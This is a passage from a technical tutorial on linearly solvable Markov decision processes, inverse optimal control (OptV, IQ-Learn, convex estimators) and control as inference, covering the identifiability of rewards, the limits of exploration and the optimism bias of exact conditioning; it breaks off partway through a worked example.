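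OptQ and OptV give the same answer when every state has its own parameter. They generally differ when the observer uses features, because a weighted sum of features for q does not translate into a weighted sum for v. OptQ is much slower, since each evaluation of L(q) requires solving the forward problem for the desirabilities. Because the second derivatives are cumbersome, Dvijotham and Todorov used BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, instead of Newton's method. They also showed that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is OptQ with uniform passive dynamics.

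### Continuous states

For continuous motion, the observer can divide time into short steps with Gaussian passive dynamics, as in the previous section. The values still need a finite description, so the third algorithm, OptVA, represents them as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions. Before weighting, these functions are scaled to add up to one at every point.

The likelihood is convex in the weights but not in the positions and widths of the bells, so OptVA alternates between finding the best weights for the current shapes and changing the shapes a little in the direction that improves the fit. A poor start could leave it in a bad local minimum, so it places the first bells by clustering the data. This is meant to put bells in the good parts of the state space, where the approximation should be finest, because a good controller spends much of its time there. Someone solving the forward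 problem has no such data to start from, and Dvijotham and Todorov conclude that choosing a representation is easier in the inverse problem.

Each evaluation also needs an average of exp(−v) over the possible next states. They computed it on a small grid around the expected next state, which becomes impossible when the state has many dimensions. They suggested using standard approximations for Gaussian integrals instead but did not test them.

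### The 2010 experiments

The first experiment used an ordinary Markov decision process, so the data did not come from OptV's own model. A demonstrator moved on a grid with obstacles and had one action for each neighbouring square, including diagonals. An action succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise sent the demonstrator to one of the other neighbours. Costs depended only on the square, and the discount factor was 0.5. Dvijotham and Todorov approximated this problem by an LMDP with uniform passive dynamics. They compared OptV with Ng and Russell's method and with two later methods, one by Abbeel and Ng and the other by Syed, Bowling and Schapire.

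OptV was the fastest on every grid size. OptQ, which is the same as the maximum entropy method here, gave the same result but took about 20 times as long. The cost of the policy that OptV inferred was 6 per cent higher than that of the optimal policy on the size-9 grid and 0.3 per cent higher on the size-40 grid. The two later methods recovered the policy exactly, as their theory guarantees, but they do not produce a cost function. Ng and Russell's heuristic does, but the value function computed from its cost function looked quite different from the true one, while OptV's was very similar.

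This is good evidence that the LMDP can stand in for an ordinary problem of this kind, but the problem is easy. With a discount factor of 0.5, a cost five steps ahead counts for only about 3 per cent of its full value, so the demonstrator barely plans ahead. More importantly, all the methods received the exact frequency of visits to each state under the optimal policy, which is equivalent to an infinite sample. The experiment therefore tests the mismatch between two models of optimal behaviour, but not the effect of sampling error.

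In the second experiment, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright and bring it nearly to rest. This time the forward problem was an LMDP on a 70 by 70 grid of positions and speeds, and the algorithms received its exact optimal transition probabilities. OptV recovered the policy with a relative error below one part in a billion.

| Method | Average cost of the inferred pendulum policy |
|---|---|
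| OptV | 13.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 41.15 |
| Syed, Bowling and Schapire | 57.21 |

An algorithm that inverts exact output from its own model should recover the costs almost perfectly, so the first row confirms that the mathematics and the code are correct. The gap between that row and the others is harder to interpret because the other methods need a list of actions. Dvijotham and Todorov gave Abbeel and Ng's method only 10 actions, to keep its running time down, and gave the other method 70. Some of the extra cost may come from these coarse lists.

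Only the third experiment used a finite sample. The pendulum had to swing like a metronome, at constant speed in either direction, and the data were 12,000 transitions from the optimal control law. OptV with a separate value for each state did poorly, which is consistent with the sensitivity seen with the small corridor sample. Before OptVA adapted the shapes of its 10 bells, its estimate only vaguely resembled the correct value function. Afterwards, the estimate was quite accurate. None of the three experiments used data from a person or an animal, although Dvijotham and Todorov recommend their methods to cognitive scientists and neuroscientists.

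### When different costs give the same policy

Dvijotham and Todorov's case for using OptV in those sciences rests on the claim that, in an LMDP, the policy determines the value function and the cost uniquely. The optimal law shows how far this is true. If x' and x'' can both follow the state x, then

u*(x'|x) / u*(x''|x) = [p(x'|x) / p(x''|x)] × exp(v(x'') − v(x')).

An observer who knows the policy and the passive dynamics can therefore compute the difference in v between two possible successors of the same state. Any other difference has to be computed by adding these differences along a chain of states. In the corridor, the transitions from A give v(A) − v(B) and the transitions from B give v(A) − v(G), so v(A) and v(B) are both determined once v(G) = 0. If the chains do not link all the states, the states fall into separate groups, and adding a different constant to v in each group leaves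 the policy unchanged.

Removing the option of waiting in A is enough to make v(B) impossible to recover from behaviour. A now always leads to B, and B leads passively to A or G with probability 1/2 each, so the demonstrator never chooses between B and another state. It goes from B to G with probability 7/8 whether the costs are log 2 in both states or zero in A and log 4 in B. Every trip from A to G visits the two states equally often, so only the sum of their costs affects behaviour.

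The same thing happens on a larger scale when a demonstrator moves on a grid to one of the four adjacent squares at every step and cannot stay put. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour. All successors of a given square therefore have the same colour, and no chain of comparisons connects black with white. Adding any amount to the cost of every black square and subtracting the same amount from the cost of every white square does not change the optimal law. A demonstrator who dislikes black squares moves exactly like one who does not mind them, because both must step on black at every other move.

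The likelihood L is flat in this direction, so OptV cannot distinguish between the solutions, even with more data. Knowing the final cost of a single goal doesn't help either, since it fixes the values only on squares of one colour. The 2010 paper's problem definition requires nonnegative state costs, which limits the possible shift between the colours, but OptV's minimisation is unconstrained and does not use that limit.

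The grid in the 2010 experiment allowed diagonal moves, which lead to a square of the same colour. In the continuous version of the pendulum, Gaussian noise gives neighbouring states common successors. The paper's examples therefore avoid this problem, but the uniqueness claim still needs the condition that the comparisons link all the states.

### What makes a reward identifiable

Even when the comparisons link every state, the cost is unique only because the LMDP does not allow costs for particular transitions. If moving from x to x' could also have its own cost, then for every value function there would be a set of transition costs that reproduces the policy. The observer could not tell whether the demonstrator avoids a step because of where it leads or because of the step itself.

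Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analysed this freedom for ordinary Markov decision processes in which the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy. If the reward may depend on the action, many rewards are consistent with a single policy. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant after seeing the demonstrator act under two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this requirement in terms of shaping. Shaping assigns a number to each state, adds it to the reward for leaving that state and subtracts it from the reward for entering it. Identification fails if shaping the true reward one way for the first environment and another way for the second can produce the same new reward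 in both.

For rewards that depend only on the state, one environment can be enough. Cao and colleagues (2021) give conditions for this case that generalise results by Kim and colleagues (2021). Some of these conditions concern the cycles of a deterministic system, and the simplest cycle that helps is a state where the system can stay put. The four-neighbour grid has no such state, and all its cycles have an even number of steps.

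*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two demonstrators who share an environment and a reward but have different discount factors identify a general reward, up to a constant, exactly when one demonstrator would identify a state-only reward. On the chessboard, a second demonstrator with a different discount factor would therefore add no useful information about the colours, but one who is free to stand still would.

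### From OptV to IQ-Learn

In their 2018 survey, Osa and colleagues list LMDPs under miscellaneous model-based methods. The idea of fitting values first and computing rewards afterwards has reappeared in methods for much larger problems.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is related to OptV. It trains an imitating policy together with a second network that learns to distinguish the imitation from the demonstrations. The second network learns roughly the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. The nearest equivalent in an LMDP is log[u*(x'|x)/p(x'|x)], which equals −v(x') − log G[z](x). OptV maximises the sum of these terms over the data, so GAIL is roughly an adversarial version of OptV that does not go on to compute a reward.

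Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest between two networks and brought back the reward. Their method fits one function Q(x,a), the value of taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards, for a demonstrator who maximises discounted reward plus entropy. The policy is proportional to exp(Q(x,a)), and the value of a state is V(x) = log Σ exp(Q(x,a)), summed over actions. The reward is then

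r(x,a) = Q(x,a) − γ × (average of V over the next state),

where γ is the discount factor. This does the same job as OptV's formula for q, and Garg and colleagues credit Dvijotham and Todorov with an earlier operator of a similar kind. The objective is concave in Q, so with one number per state and action it has a single maximum. That guarantee no longer covers the training itself once a neural network represents Q.

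IQ-Learn can learn from sampled transitions, without a formula for the dynamics. With one demonstration per task, it came close to the demonstrator's score on each of five simulated locomotion tasks. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid body, it scored 5,227 against the demonstrator's 5,313, while the best of three competing methods scored 645.

The rewards that IQ-Learn recovers had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards in a task with a hopping robot, but they need more caution because demonstrations alone cannot determine the reward. Adding the same number to Q for every action in a state changes the reward but not the policy. IQ-Learn chooses among these rewards with a penalty, for example on the squared reward. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so one cannot simply reuse them in a new environment. They also describe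 a variant that learns rewards that depend only on the state.

### Convex methods for other demonstrators

An LMDP demonstrator chooses the probabilities of its next state directly. *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems* (Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. Its demonstrator chooses among actions whose effects are partly random, and both the dynamics and the costs may change over time. The demonstrator minimises the sum of state costs and the KL divergence of its behaviour from a reference. The optimal probability of an action then depends exponentially on the average cost-to-go of the states it leads to. If the cost-to-go is a weighted sum of features, the negative log-likelihood is again a linear function plus log-sum-exp terms, so it is convex.

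In general this requires a separate set of weights for every observation. In practice, Garrabe and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the cost stays the same and that the demonstrator looks only one step ahead. The cost-to-go is then simply the cost, so their algorithm recovers the cost directly. In a simulated pendulum task, it took 40 seconds on average, compared with 25 and 28 minutes for two maximum entropy methods, and its costs were closer to the true one. However, the data came from a controller that looked only one step ahead, so they suited this algorithm better than the other two.

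One of their results shows that a controller can work well without the correct cost. The true cost for a pendulum was the squared angle plus 0.01 times the squared speed. The algorithm's features could not express this formula, and it inferred a cost of 6.09 times the absolute angle plus 4.48 times the absolute speed. When the angle and speed are both one unit, the angle term is 100 times the speed term in the true cost but only about 1.4 times in the inferred cost. A controller using the inferred cost still balanced the pendulum.

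Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, return to a demonstrator who always takes an optimal action. They fit the cost and the value function together, using the gap

ψ(x,a) = ℓ(x,a) + α × (average of v over the next state) − v(x).

The gap is what the demonstrator would lose by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. It must be nonnegative for every action and zero for the actions that the demonstrator takes. In the jam on the drive home, the gap is zero for taking the exit, and for staying it is the sitting cost minus 28 minutes. The estimator minimises the average gap over the observed actions while keeping the gap nonnegative everywhere. A further constraint rules out the solution in which all costs are zero. Restricting the functions to polynomials makes this a convex problem, which standard software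 can solve without repeatedly solving the forward problem.

Wang, Zhang and Ringh prove that the estimator is consistent, in the sense that the demonstrator's behaviour becomes optimal under the estimated cost as the sample and the degree of the polynomials grow. The estimate need not approach the true cost, since several costs may fit. In their example, a demonstrator always chooses a = 0, which is optimal for a cost of a² and also for a⁴. They leave identifiability to later work.

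All these methods assume that the recorded states are exact. In the small corridor sample, one misread arrival could change the estimated cost of B from log 2 to zero. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) extends the 2025 estimator to noisy measurements. With polynomials, the estimator needs only averages of powers and products of the states and actions, which can be corrected if the distribution of the noise is known. For instance, if the noise has mean zero, the average of a squared measurement exceeds the true average by the variance of the noise. The paper combines these corrections with the constraints imposed by the known dynamics and proves that the extended estimator is also consistent.

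They also criticise maximum entropy methods for assuming that behaviour follows an exponential distribution, which is not always true in practice. Their alternative assumes that the demonstrator never chooses a worse action, so it cannot use the frequency of such choices to estimate how strong a preference is.

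## Optimal control as inference about optimality variables

In an LMDP, the probability of a trajectory under optimal control is its passive probability times exp(−total state cost), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales the result. Control as inference builds on this similarity. The method is to imagine an agent that acts without regard to reward, suppose that every step still turned out well, and infer which actions the agent probably took.

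### The graphical model

A *graphical model* is a set of random variables together with a diagram showing which of them depend directly on which. Levine builds his from states, actions and optimality variables. Each state depends on the previous state and action through the transition probabilities p(x'|x,a). The actions have a *prior* p(a|x), which ignores the rewards and which Levine takes to be uniform. The *optimality variable* O_t, attached to step t, is true or false, with

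P(O_t true | x_t, a_t) = exp(r(x_t, a_t)).

This is a probability only if no reward is above zero. By Bayes' rule, the *posterior* probability of a trajectory, given that every optimality variable is true, is proportional to

p(x₁) × Π p(a_t|x_t) p(x_{t+1}|x_t,a_t) × exp(Σ r(x_t,a_t)).

Suppose the agent in the corridor has two actions in each state, forward and back, where "back" in A means waiting there. Each action has prior probability 1/2. The reward is −log 2 in A and B, so O_t is true with probability 1/2 in those states, and it is always true in G.

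Suppose 11,000 walkers start at A in the corridor. At every step in A or B, each walker tosses one fair coin to choose a direction and another to decide whether O_t is true. Like Kappen's particles, walkers can disappear, which here happens when O_t is false, so only about 1,000 reach G. About 750 of these went from A to B on their first move, compared with half of all walkers, and about 690 took the direct route. These proportions match the optimal LMDP controller's probabilities, 3/4 and 11/16, even though the walkers chose their directions without regard to G.

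### Passing messages backwards

Simulating walkers is wasteful when few of them survive. *Message passing* gets the same probabilities from one backward sweep through time. Let β_t(x,a) be the probability that all optimality variables from step t to the last step T are true, given state x and action a at step t. Let β_t(x) be the same probability given only the state. These numbers are the *backward messages*. At the last step β_T(x,a) = exp(r(x,a)), and at earlier steps

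β_t(x,a) = exp(r(x,a)) Σ p(x'|x,a) β_{t+1}(x').

At every step, averaging over the prior gives the message for the state:

β_t(x) = Σ p(a|x) β_t(x,a).

Bayes' rule then gives the policy as a ratio of messages:

P(a | x, O_t to O_T true) = p(a|x) β_t(x,a) / β_t(x).

The optimality variables before step t drop out because, given the current state, they carry no further information about the current action.

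In the corridor, the messages for A and B are 1/2 and 1/2 at the last step, 1/4 and 3/8 one step earlier, and 5/32 and 5/16 one step before that. These are the numbers z iteration produces, so each round amounts to adding one step to the task. The policy depends on how many steps remain. If only one more step follows the current one, the agent in A goes forward with probability 1/2, because ending in A then has the same cost as ending in B. With two more steps the probability is 3/5, with three it is 2/3, and it approaches 3/4 as the task gets longer.

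### Messages, soft values and desirabilities

Levine takes logarithms of the messages to bring out their meaning. Write Q_t(x,a) = log β_t(x,a) and V_t(x) = log β_t(x). The average over actions becomes

V_t(x) = log Σ p(a|x) exp(Q_t(x,a)),

which is a soft maximum of the action values, weighted by the prior. If action a always leads from x to the same next state x', the other recursion becomes

Q_t(x,a) = r(x,a) + V_{t+1}(x').

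Together, these equations form the Bellman equation for rewards, with a soft maximum in place of the hard one. When an action's outcome is partly random, the last term is the logarithm of the average of exp(V) instead of the average of V, which changes the agent's attitude to risk.

The link to LMDPs appears when one removes the actions from the equations. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that r = −q(x). Substituting the recursion for β_t(x,a) into the average over actions gives

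β_t(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) β_{t+1}(x'),

where p(x'|x) = Σ p(a|x) p(x'|x,a). This is the linear Bellman equation of an LMDP, with β in place of z. The desirability of a state is therefore the probability that every remaining optimality variable comes out true if the system starts there and nobody steers it. The passive dynamics are the movements that result when actions simply follow the prior.

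The equation stays linear when rewards depend on actions too. Let c(x) be the sum of p(a|x) exp(r(x,a)) over all actions. Dividing each term by c(x) gives a new prior, and −log c(x) replaces the state cost. Conversely, Levine notes that one can move any non-uniform prior into the reward, so assuming a uniform prior loses no generality. An action with prior odds of three to one behaves exactly like an action with even odds and an extra reward of log 3, so an observer cannot tell from the posterior policy which of the two it is.

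*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) derives the linear equation for deterministic systems and remarks that the literature on maximum entropy control does not seem to mention it explicitly. Dvijotham and Todorov's 2010 result about Ziebart's method came close to stating it.

### What the posterior policy maximises

The derivation so far contains no maximisation, so it is not obvious in what sense the posterior policy is a good one. When the dynamics are deterministic, comparing it with an arbitrary policy π settles the matter. From a given starting state x₁, π generates a trajectory with probability Π π(a_t|x_t). The posterior probability of the same trajectory is Π p(a_t|x_t) × exp(Σ r(x_t,a_t)) / β₁(x₁). The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is the average, under π, of the logarithm of their ratio:

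KL = log β₁(x₁) − average under π of Σ [ r(x_t,a_t) − log( π(a_t|x_t) / p(a_t|x_t) ) ].

Because a KL divergence is never negative, the expected reward minus the KL divergence from the prior is at most log β₁(x₁) for any policy, and only the posterior policy reaches this limit. If the prior is uniform over K actions in every state, the divergence at each step is log K minus the entropy of π. The posterior policy then maximises expected reward plus policy entropy, which is the objective of *maximum entropy control*.

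In the corridor, the posterior policy spends on average 16/11 steps in A and 12/11 in B. The expected state cost is 28/11 × log 2, about 1.76, and the expected KL cost is about 0.63. Their sum is log 11, about 2.40, which equals both −log β(A) for a long task and the value function computed earlier. Control as inference derives this trade-off between state cost and KL cost from the exponential weighting of trajectories, the reverse of Todorov's derivation.

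### The older duality of control and estimation

Rudolf Kalman noticed a correspondence between control and inference in the paper that introduced the Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the equation for the variance of the filter's estimate has the same form as the equation for the curvature of the value function in a control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, except that time runs in the opposite direction.

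Despite half a century of interest, no one had found a simple way to extend Kalman's correspondence between optimal control and estimation to other systems. *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) gave two reasons. First, the correspondence requires transposing the matrix that describes the dynamics, and a nonlinear function has no transpose. Second, it matches the wrong quantities. If the value function is ½Vx², then exp(−½Vx²) is a bell curve with variance 1/V, so a steep value function should correspond to a narrow distribution, but in Kalman's version it corresponds to a wide one.

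Todorov therefore replaced the Kalman filter with the information filter, which tracks the inverse of the variance. The new correspondence extends to nonlinear and discrete systems. In the discrete case, a hidden state moves according to the passive dynamics and produces a binary measurement at each step, which is 0 with probability g(x). If q(x) = −log g(x), the probability that the present and future measurements are all 0, given the current state x, is proportional to exp(−v(x)). A measurement of 0 has the same role as a true O_t in Levine's tutorial ten years later, although Todorov's model has no separate variables for actions.

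Todorov found a corresponding control problem for every estimation problem of the kind he considered. In the other direction, he found corresponding estimation problems only for control problems whose Bellman equation becomes linear, and he conjectured that other control problems may have none.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, credit Todorov with the message-passing interpretation and apply the KL divergence to whole trajectories. Their total expected cost is the KL divergence of the controlled trajectory distribution from the passive distribution weighted by exp(−state cost). Minimising it is therefore an inference problem, and one can use approximate inference when exact inference requires too much computation.

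They tested this on towers of blocks at locations around a ring. Under the passive dynamics, a random block moves to a neighbouring location or stays where it is. Exact inference with four blocks, six locations and 11 steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a fast approximation that passes messages around the diagram even where it contains loops, found correct plans with four locations but often failed to converge with more. A slower refinement found a correct plan in every test with a fixed goal, and handled a task with 40 blocks, eight locations and 80 steps.

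### What event does O_t stand for?

The probability of O_t depends only on the immediate reward, whereas whether an action is optimal depends on everything that follows. Levine's description of O_t as true when step t is optimal therefore can't be taken literally. In the drive home example, the optimal action for a driver in the jam is to take the exit, which takes 6 minutes. With rewards in minutes, the reward for that step is −6, so O_t is true with probability exp(−6), or about 1 in 400. If a step took no time, O_t would be true with probability 1, even if the step led to a road with no way home.

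Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, define the optimality event literally. A state and action are optimal at step t if an agent that has taken optimal actions up to then arrives in that state, and the action is optimal there. A driver who knows the roads and the odds of a jam, for example, knows which action is optimal in the jam. The event has a probability between 0 and 1 only because chance affects which states the agent reaches, or because the agent doesn't know how the world works, and neither reason involves exp(r).

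O_t makes more sense as a test that a step may pass or fail, like the second coin of the walkers or Todorov's binary measurement. Levine also shows that the same calculations work without O_t, by giving each state and action the weight exp(r(x,a)), multiplying the weights along each trajectory and normalising. Rewards can then be positive. The results of the previous sections don't depend on what O_t means, but the choice of exp(r) as the weight and the claim that an agent behaves like the survivors of a test still need to be justified.

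### Why an exponential?

Levine concedes that the exponential likelihood may at first look "peculiar and arbitrary", but defends it because it leads to a natural posterior. Tarbouriech and colleagues repeat the two adjectives and attribute the likelihood's popularity to mathematical convenience. On this view, Levine's argument is circular because he picks the likelihood that produces maximum entropy control and then presents maximum entropy control as the result of inference.

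A partial justification for the exponential is that it gives equal weight to all trajectories of the same length and total reward. Suppose O_t is instead true with probability f(r) for some other function f. Conditioning on all the optimality variables then weights each trajectory by the product of f(r) over its steps. If f(r) = 1 + r/10, two steps with rewards of −5 get a weight of ½ × ½ = ¼, while rewards of 0 and −10 get a weight of zero, although both pairs add up to −10. The only continuous positive functions that always give equal weight in such cases are f(r) = c exp(kr). The constant c cancels in the posterior, and k is one divided by the temperature.

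If only the total reward of a trajectory matters, and each step has its own independent test, then the probability of passing a test must be exponential in the reward. This does not explain why a rational agent should want to imitate the trajectories that pass every test. To justify that, one must directly defend the trade-off between reward and entropy, or between state cost and control cost.

### Other probability models lead to other controllers

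Without a separate test for each step, inference can find policies that maximise ordinary expected return, with no entropy term. Toussaint and Storkey (2006) did this in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*. *Forward and Backward Bellman equations improve the efficiency of EM algorithm* (2021) uses the same idea for teams whose members each see only part of the situation. In its model, the task stops at a random time, and a single binary variable o is attached to the last step. The probability that o is true rises linearly with the reward of that step, from 0 for the lowest possible reward to 1 for the highest.

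If the task stops after t steps with probability (1−γ)γᵗ, the overall probability that o is true equals the expected discounted return, up to a fixed scale and offset. The policy that makes o most likely to be true therefore also has the highest expected discounted return.

Toussaint and Storkey search for this policy with *expectation maximisation* (EM), a standard method for models with hidden variables. Each round computes the distribution over trajectories under the current policy, given that o is true, and then fits a new policy to it. *Efficient Inference in Markov Control Problems* (2012) writes this distribution as the probability of the trajectory under the current policy, multiplied by the reward at its end and divided by the expected return. The reward is not exponentiated.

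A single choice between rewards of 1 and 3 shows the difference. Suppose o is true with a probability proportional to the reward, and the initial policy picks each option half the time. The policy picks the better option with probability 75 per cent after one round of EM and 90 per cent after two, and this probability approaches 100 per cent with further rounds. Control as inference gives 88 per cent because it conditions on success only once and does not use the result as a new prior.

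Ito and Kashima keep the exponential likelihood and change the next step. Maximum entropy control picks the policy whose trajectories have the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes it as a special case. The resulting policy minimises

(1/η) log( average of exp(ηΦ) ),

where Φ is the total cost plus the sum of log π(a_t|x_t) along the trajectory, and η sets the member of the family. For small η this is roughly the mean of Φ plus η/2 times its variance. A positive η therefore makes the agent avoid risk, a negative η makes it seek risk, and as η approaches zero the result is ordinary maximum entropy control. The exact posterior policy is the limit as η approaches −1, so it seeks risk. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) takes the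 correspondence to continuous time.

All these policies are the same when the dynamics are deterministic, even though the policy makes the trajectory random. The choice of divergence therefore has no effect in the corridor, but it matters for a driver who may encounter a traffic jam.

### Agents that do not know their world

The derivation assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards are known. In reinforcement learning the agent has to discover them, and many algorithms use the same equations with estimates in place of the true values. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that this substitution loses essential information about uncertainty. A learning agent should sometimes try an action because its reward is uncertain, but an estimate of the average reward does not show how uncertain it is.

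Their counterexample has N actions and no states to track. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. Every other action gives 0.999. If there are many rounds, the agent should try action 2 immediately, because one trial reveals which case holds. It should then stay with action 2 if the reward was 2, and otherwise switch to action 1 for good.

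The *regret* of an agent is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. The best strategy loses 3 in the bad case and nothing in the good one, so its average regret is 1.5. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one of the two cases at random before each round, according to its current beliefs, and acts as if that case were true. In the good case it wastes one round on average before it tries action 2, and in the bad case it loses 3, so its average regret is 2.

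Soft Q-learning, the algorithm that follows from control as inference, uses only the average reward of action 2, which is zero. With ten actions and a temperature of 1, the agent tries action 2 about once in 25 rounds, and with 100 actions about once in 270. At lower temperatures it tries action 2 less often. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that regret grows in proportion to N even at the most favourable temperature, at which the agent picks actions almost uniformly at random.

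*K-learning*, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, fixes this with a small change. It exponentiates each possible reward before averaging over the agent's beliefs. For action 2, the average of exp(2) and exp(−2) is 3.76, compared with exp(1), or 2.72, for action 1. The agent is now more likely to choose the uncertain action than any other single action, and the regret is at most 2.2. In larger problems, K-learning approximates this effect by adding a bonus to the rewards of actions that the agent has rarely tried.

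The problem is worse when the agent has to explore several steps in a row. In an example by Tarbouriech and colleagues, each episode starts at the left end of a chain of L states. At every state the agent can leave for a reward of zero or move right for a tiny penalty. The last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. The optimal policy is to leave at once if that reward is −1 and to go all the way if it is 1, so moving a few steps and then leaving is never optimal.

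| Method | Expected number of episodes to reach the end of the chain |
|---|---|
| Best possible strategy | 1 |
| Control as inference, e.g. soft Q-learning | grows as 2^L |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| VAPOR | 1 |

Soft Q-learning leaves the chain with a probability of about 1/2 at each state. In a chain of 20 states, it has to make 19 such choices correctly, so it needs more than half a million episodes on average to reach the last state. The optimality event that Tarbouriech and colleagues define avoids this problem. An agent that has already moved right can only be on an optimal path if the last state gives a reward of 1, so given that its earlier actions were optimal, it should continue. Computing the exact probability of this event usually takes too much computation. Their algorithm, VAPOR, approximates it by solving a convex optimization problem, and they prove a bound on its regret.

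O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that the existing algorithms perform very well where exploration is not the main difficulty, and that one can treat the probabilities as dummy variables in a calculation rather than as the agent's beliefs about what is optimal. This defence of the algorithms is sound, and it applies fully to the corridor, where the agent knows everything. But accepting it means giving up the claim that a learning agent using these equations is doing Bayesian inference about its world.

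### When the model only describes a demonstrator

An observer who wants to infer costs, however, needs the model to predict how often the demonstrator makes each choice, whether or not her choices are wise. The meaning of O_t doesn't matter for this purpose, because the variable disappears from the predicted probabilities. The agent's poor exploration isn't a flaw in the model here either, because people may also explore badly.

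The exponential, however, becomes a factual claim about the demonstrator. From the driver's odds of nine to one in the jam, the observer inferred a difference of log 9 between the returns. If she instead chooses each option with probability proportional to its reward, measured from some minimum, as after the first round of EM, the same odds mean that one reward is nine times the other. If both rewards double, the exponential model predicts odds of 81 to one, while the proportional model still predicts nine to one. Seeing her in jams of different lengths would therefore help the observer choose between the models, but seeing more jams of the same kind would not.

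Uncertainty about the world matters when the demonstrator is still learning. Suppose she faces the problem with N actions, action 2 has reward −2, and she follows the best strategy. She takes action 2 in the first round and action 1 in every later round. An observer who assumes that she knew the rewards all along treats the first choice as a mistake. After 20 rounds, he sees odds of 19 to one and infers that the two rewards differ by log 19, about 2.9. After 200 rounds, he infers log 199, about 5.3. The true difference is 3, and his first estimate is close to it only by coincidence. The longer he watches, the more strongly he concludes that she dislikes action 2, because he treats one sensible experiment as an error whose estimated rate falls with every round. To avoid this, he would need a model of what she believed in each round as well as what she wanted.

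## What conditioning on optimality assumes about chance

In the corridor, an agent that chooses to go forward always does, but on the drive home the road may be jammed whatever the driver chooses. An observer who learns that every step of a trip turned out well learns something about both the driver's choices and the traffic. Exact inference updates beliefs about both, so the policy it produces suits a driver who can count on clear roads.

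### Lucky transitions

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next state, given that the optimality variables from step t onwards are all true, is

P(x' | x, a, O_t to O_T true) = p(x'|x,a) β_{t+1}(x') / Σ p(y|x,a) β_{t+1}(y),

where the sum runs over all possible next states y, and β is the backward message from the previous section. These *posterior dynamics* make states with good prospects more likely than they really are. They match the true dynamics only if all possible next states have equally good prospects, which is trivially so when there is only one. Levine points out that a random starting state shifts in the same way.

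The shift also affects the value of an action. Taking logarithms of the recursion for β_t(x,a) gives

Q_t(x,a) = r(x,a) + log Σ p(x'|x,a) exp(V_{t+1}(x')),

whereas an ordinary Bellman equation has the plain average Σ p(x'|x,a) V_{t+1}(x') as its last term. The logarithm of an average exponential is never below the plain average, so Levine calls this update optimistic. If the possible values lie close together, the excess is about half their variance. If they lie far apart, the best outcome dominates. An outcome with value V* and probability p* guarantees that the last term is at least V* + log p*, so a fair coin flip can lower the value by at most log 2, about 0.69, compared with being sure of the better result. It makes no difference how terrible the worse result is.

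### A single gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action with a reward of −1 and a risky one that gives 0 or −10 with equal probability. The two actions have equal prior probability. Their messages are

- safe: exp(−1) = 0.368
- risky: ½ exp(0) + ½ exp(−10) = 0.500

Under exact conditioning, the agent therefore picks the risky action with probability 0.500 / (0.500 + 0.368), or 57.6 per cent. If the agent used the average reward of the gamble, −5, the probability would be exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(−1)), or 1.8 per cent.

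Given the risky action and a true optimality variable, the posterior probability of the bad outcome is about 1 in 22,000. Trajectories in the posterior have an average reward of −0.42. But an agent that follows the posterior policy still faces the coin's actual odds, so its average reward is −3.30. A policy based on each action's expected reward gets −1.07 on average.

The same thing happens on the drive home if the city closes the motorway exit and waiting out a jam takes 100 minutes. From the car park exit, the motorway then takes 34 minutes on average and the back streets take 22. With rewards in minutes, the motorway's cost under exact conditioning is 12 + log(4/3), or about 12.3, so the modelled driver almost always takes it. The cost would still be about 12.3 if a jam took 1,000 minutes.

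Rawat describes this optimism as an artefact of exact inference. However, the preference for the gamble comes from exponentiating the reward, and conditioning on success does not always produce it. In the models with a single success variable from the previous section, the probability of success rises linearly with the reward, so the ranking of the actions always follows their average rewards. For example, if the probability of success is 0 for a reward of −10 and 1 for a reward of 0, the safe action succeeds with probability 0.9 and the risky one with probability 0.5, and conditioning on success picks the safe action 64 per cent of the time. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction between conditioning on one success at the end and weighting trajectories by exponentiated reward.

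### Inferring rewards from a cautious demonstrator

Suppose an observer sees a demonstrator choose the safe action 98 per cent of the time. The observer knows that the safe action has a reward of −1 and the gamble's good outcome has a reward of 0, and wants to infer the reward of the bad outcome.

If he assumes that the demonstrator uses plain averages, odds of 49 to one mean that the gamble is worse than the safe action by log 49, or about 3.9. The gamble's average reward is then −4.9, so the bad outcome has a reward of about −9.8.

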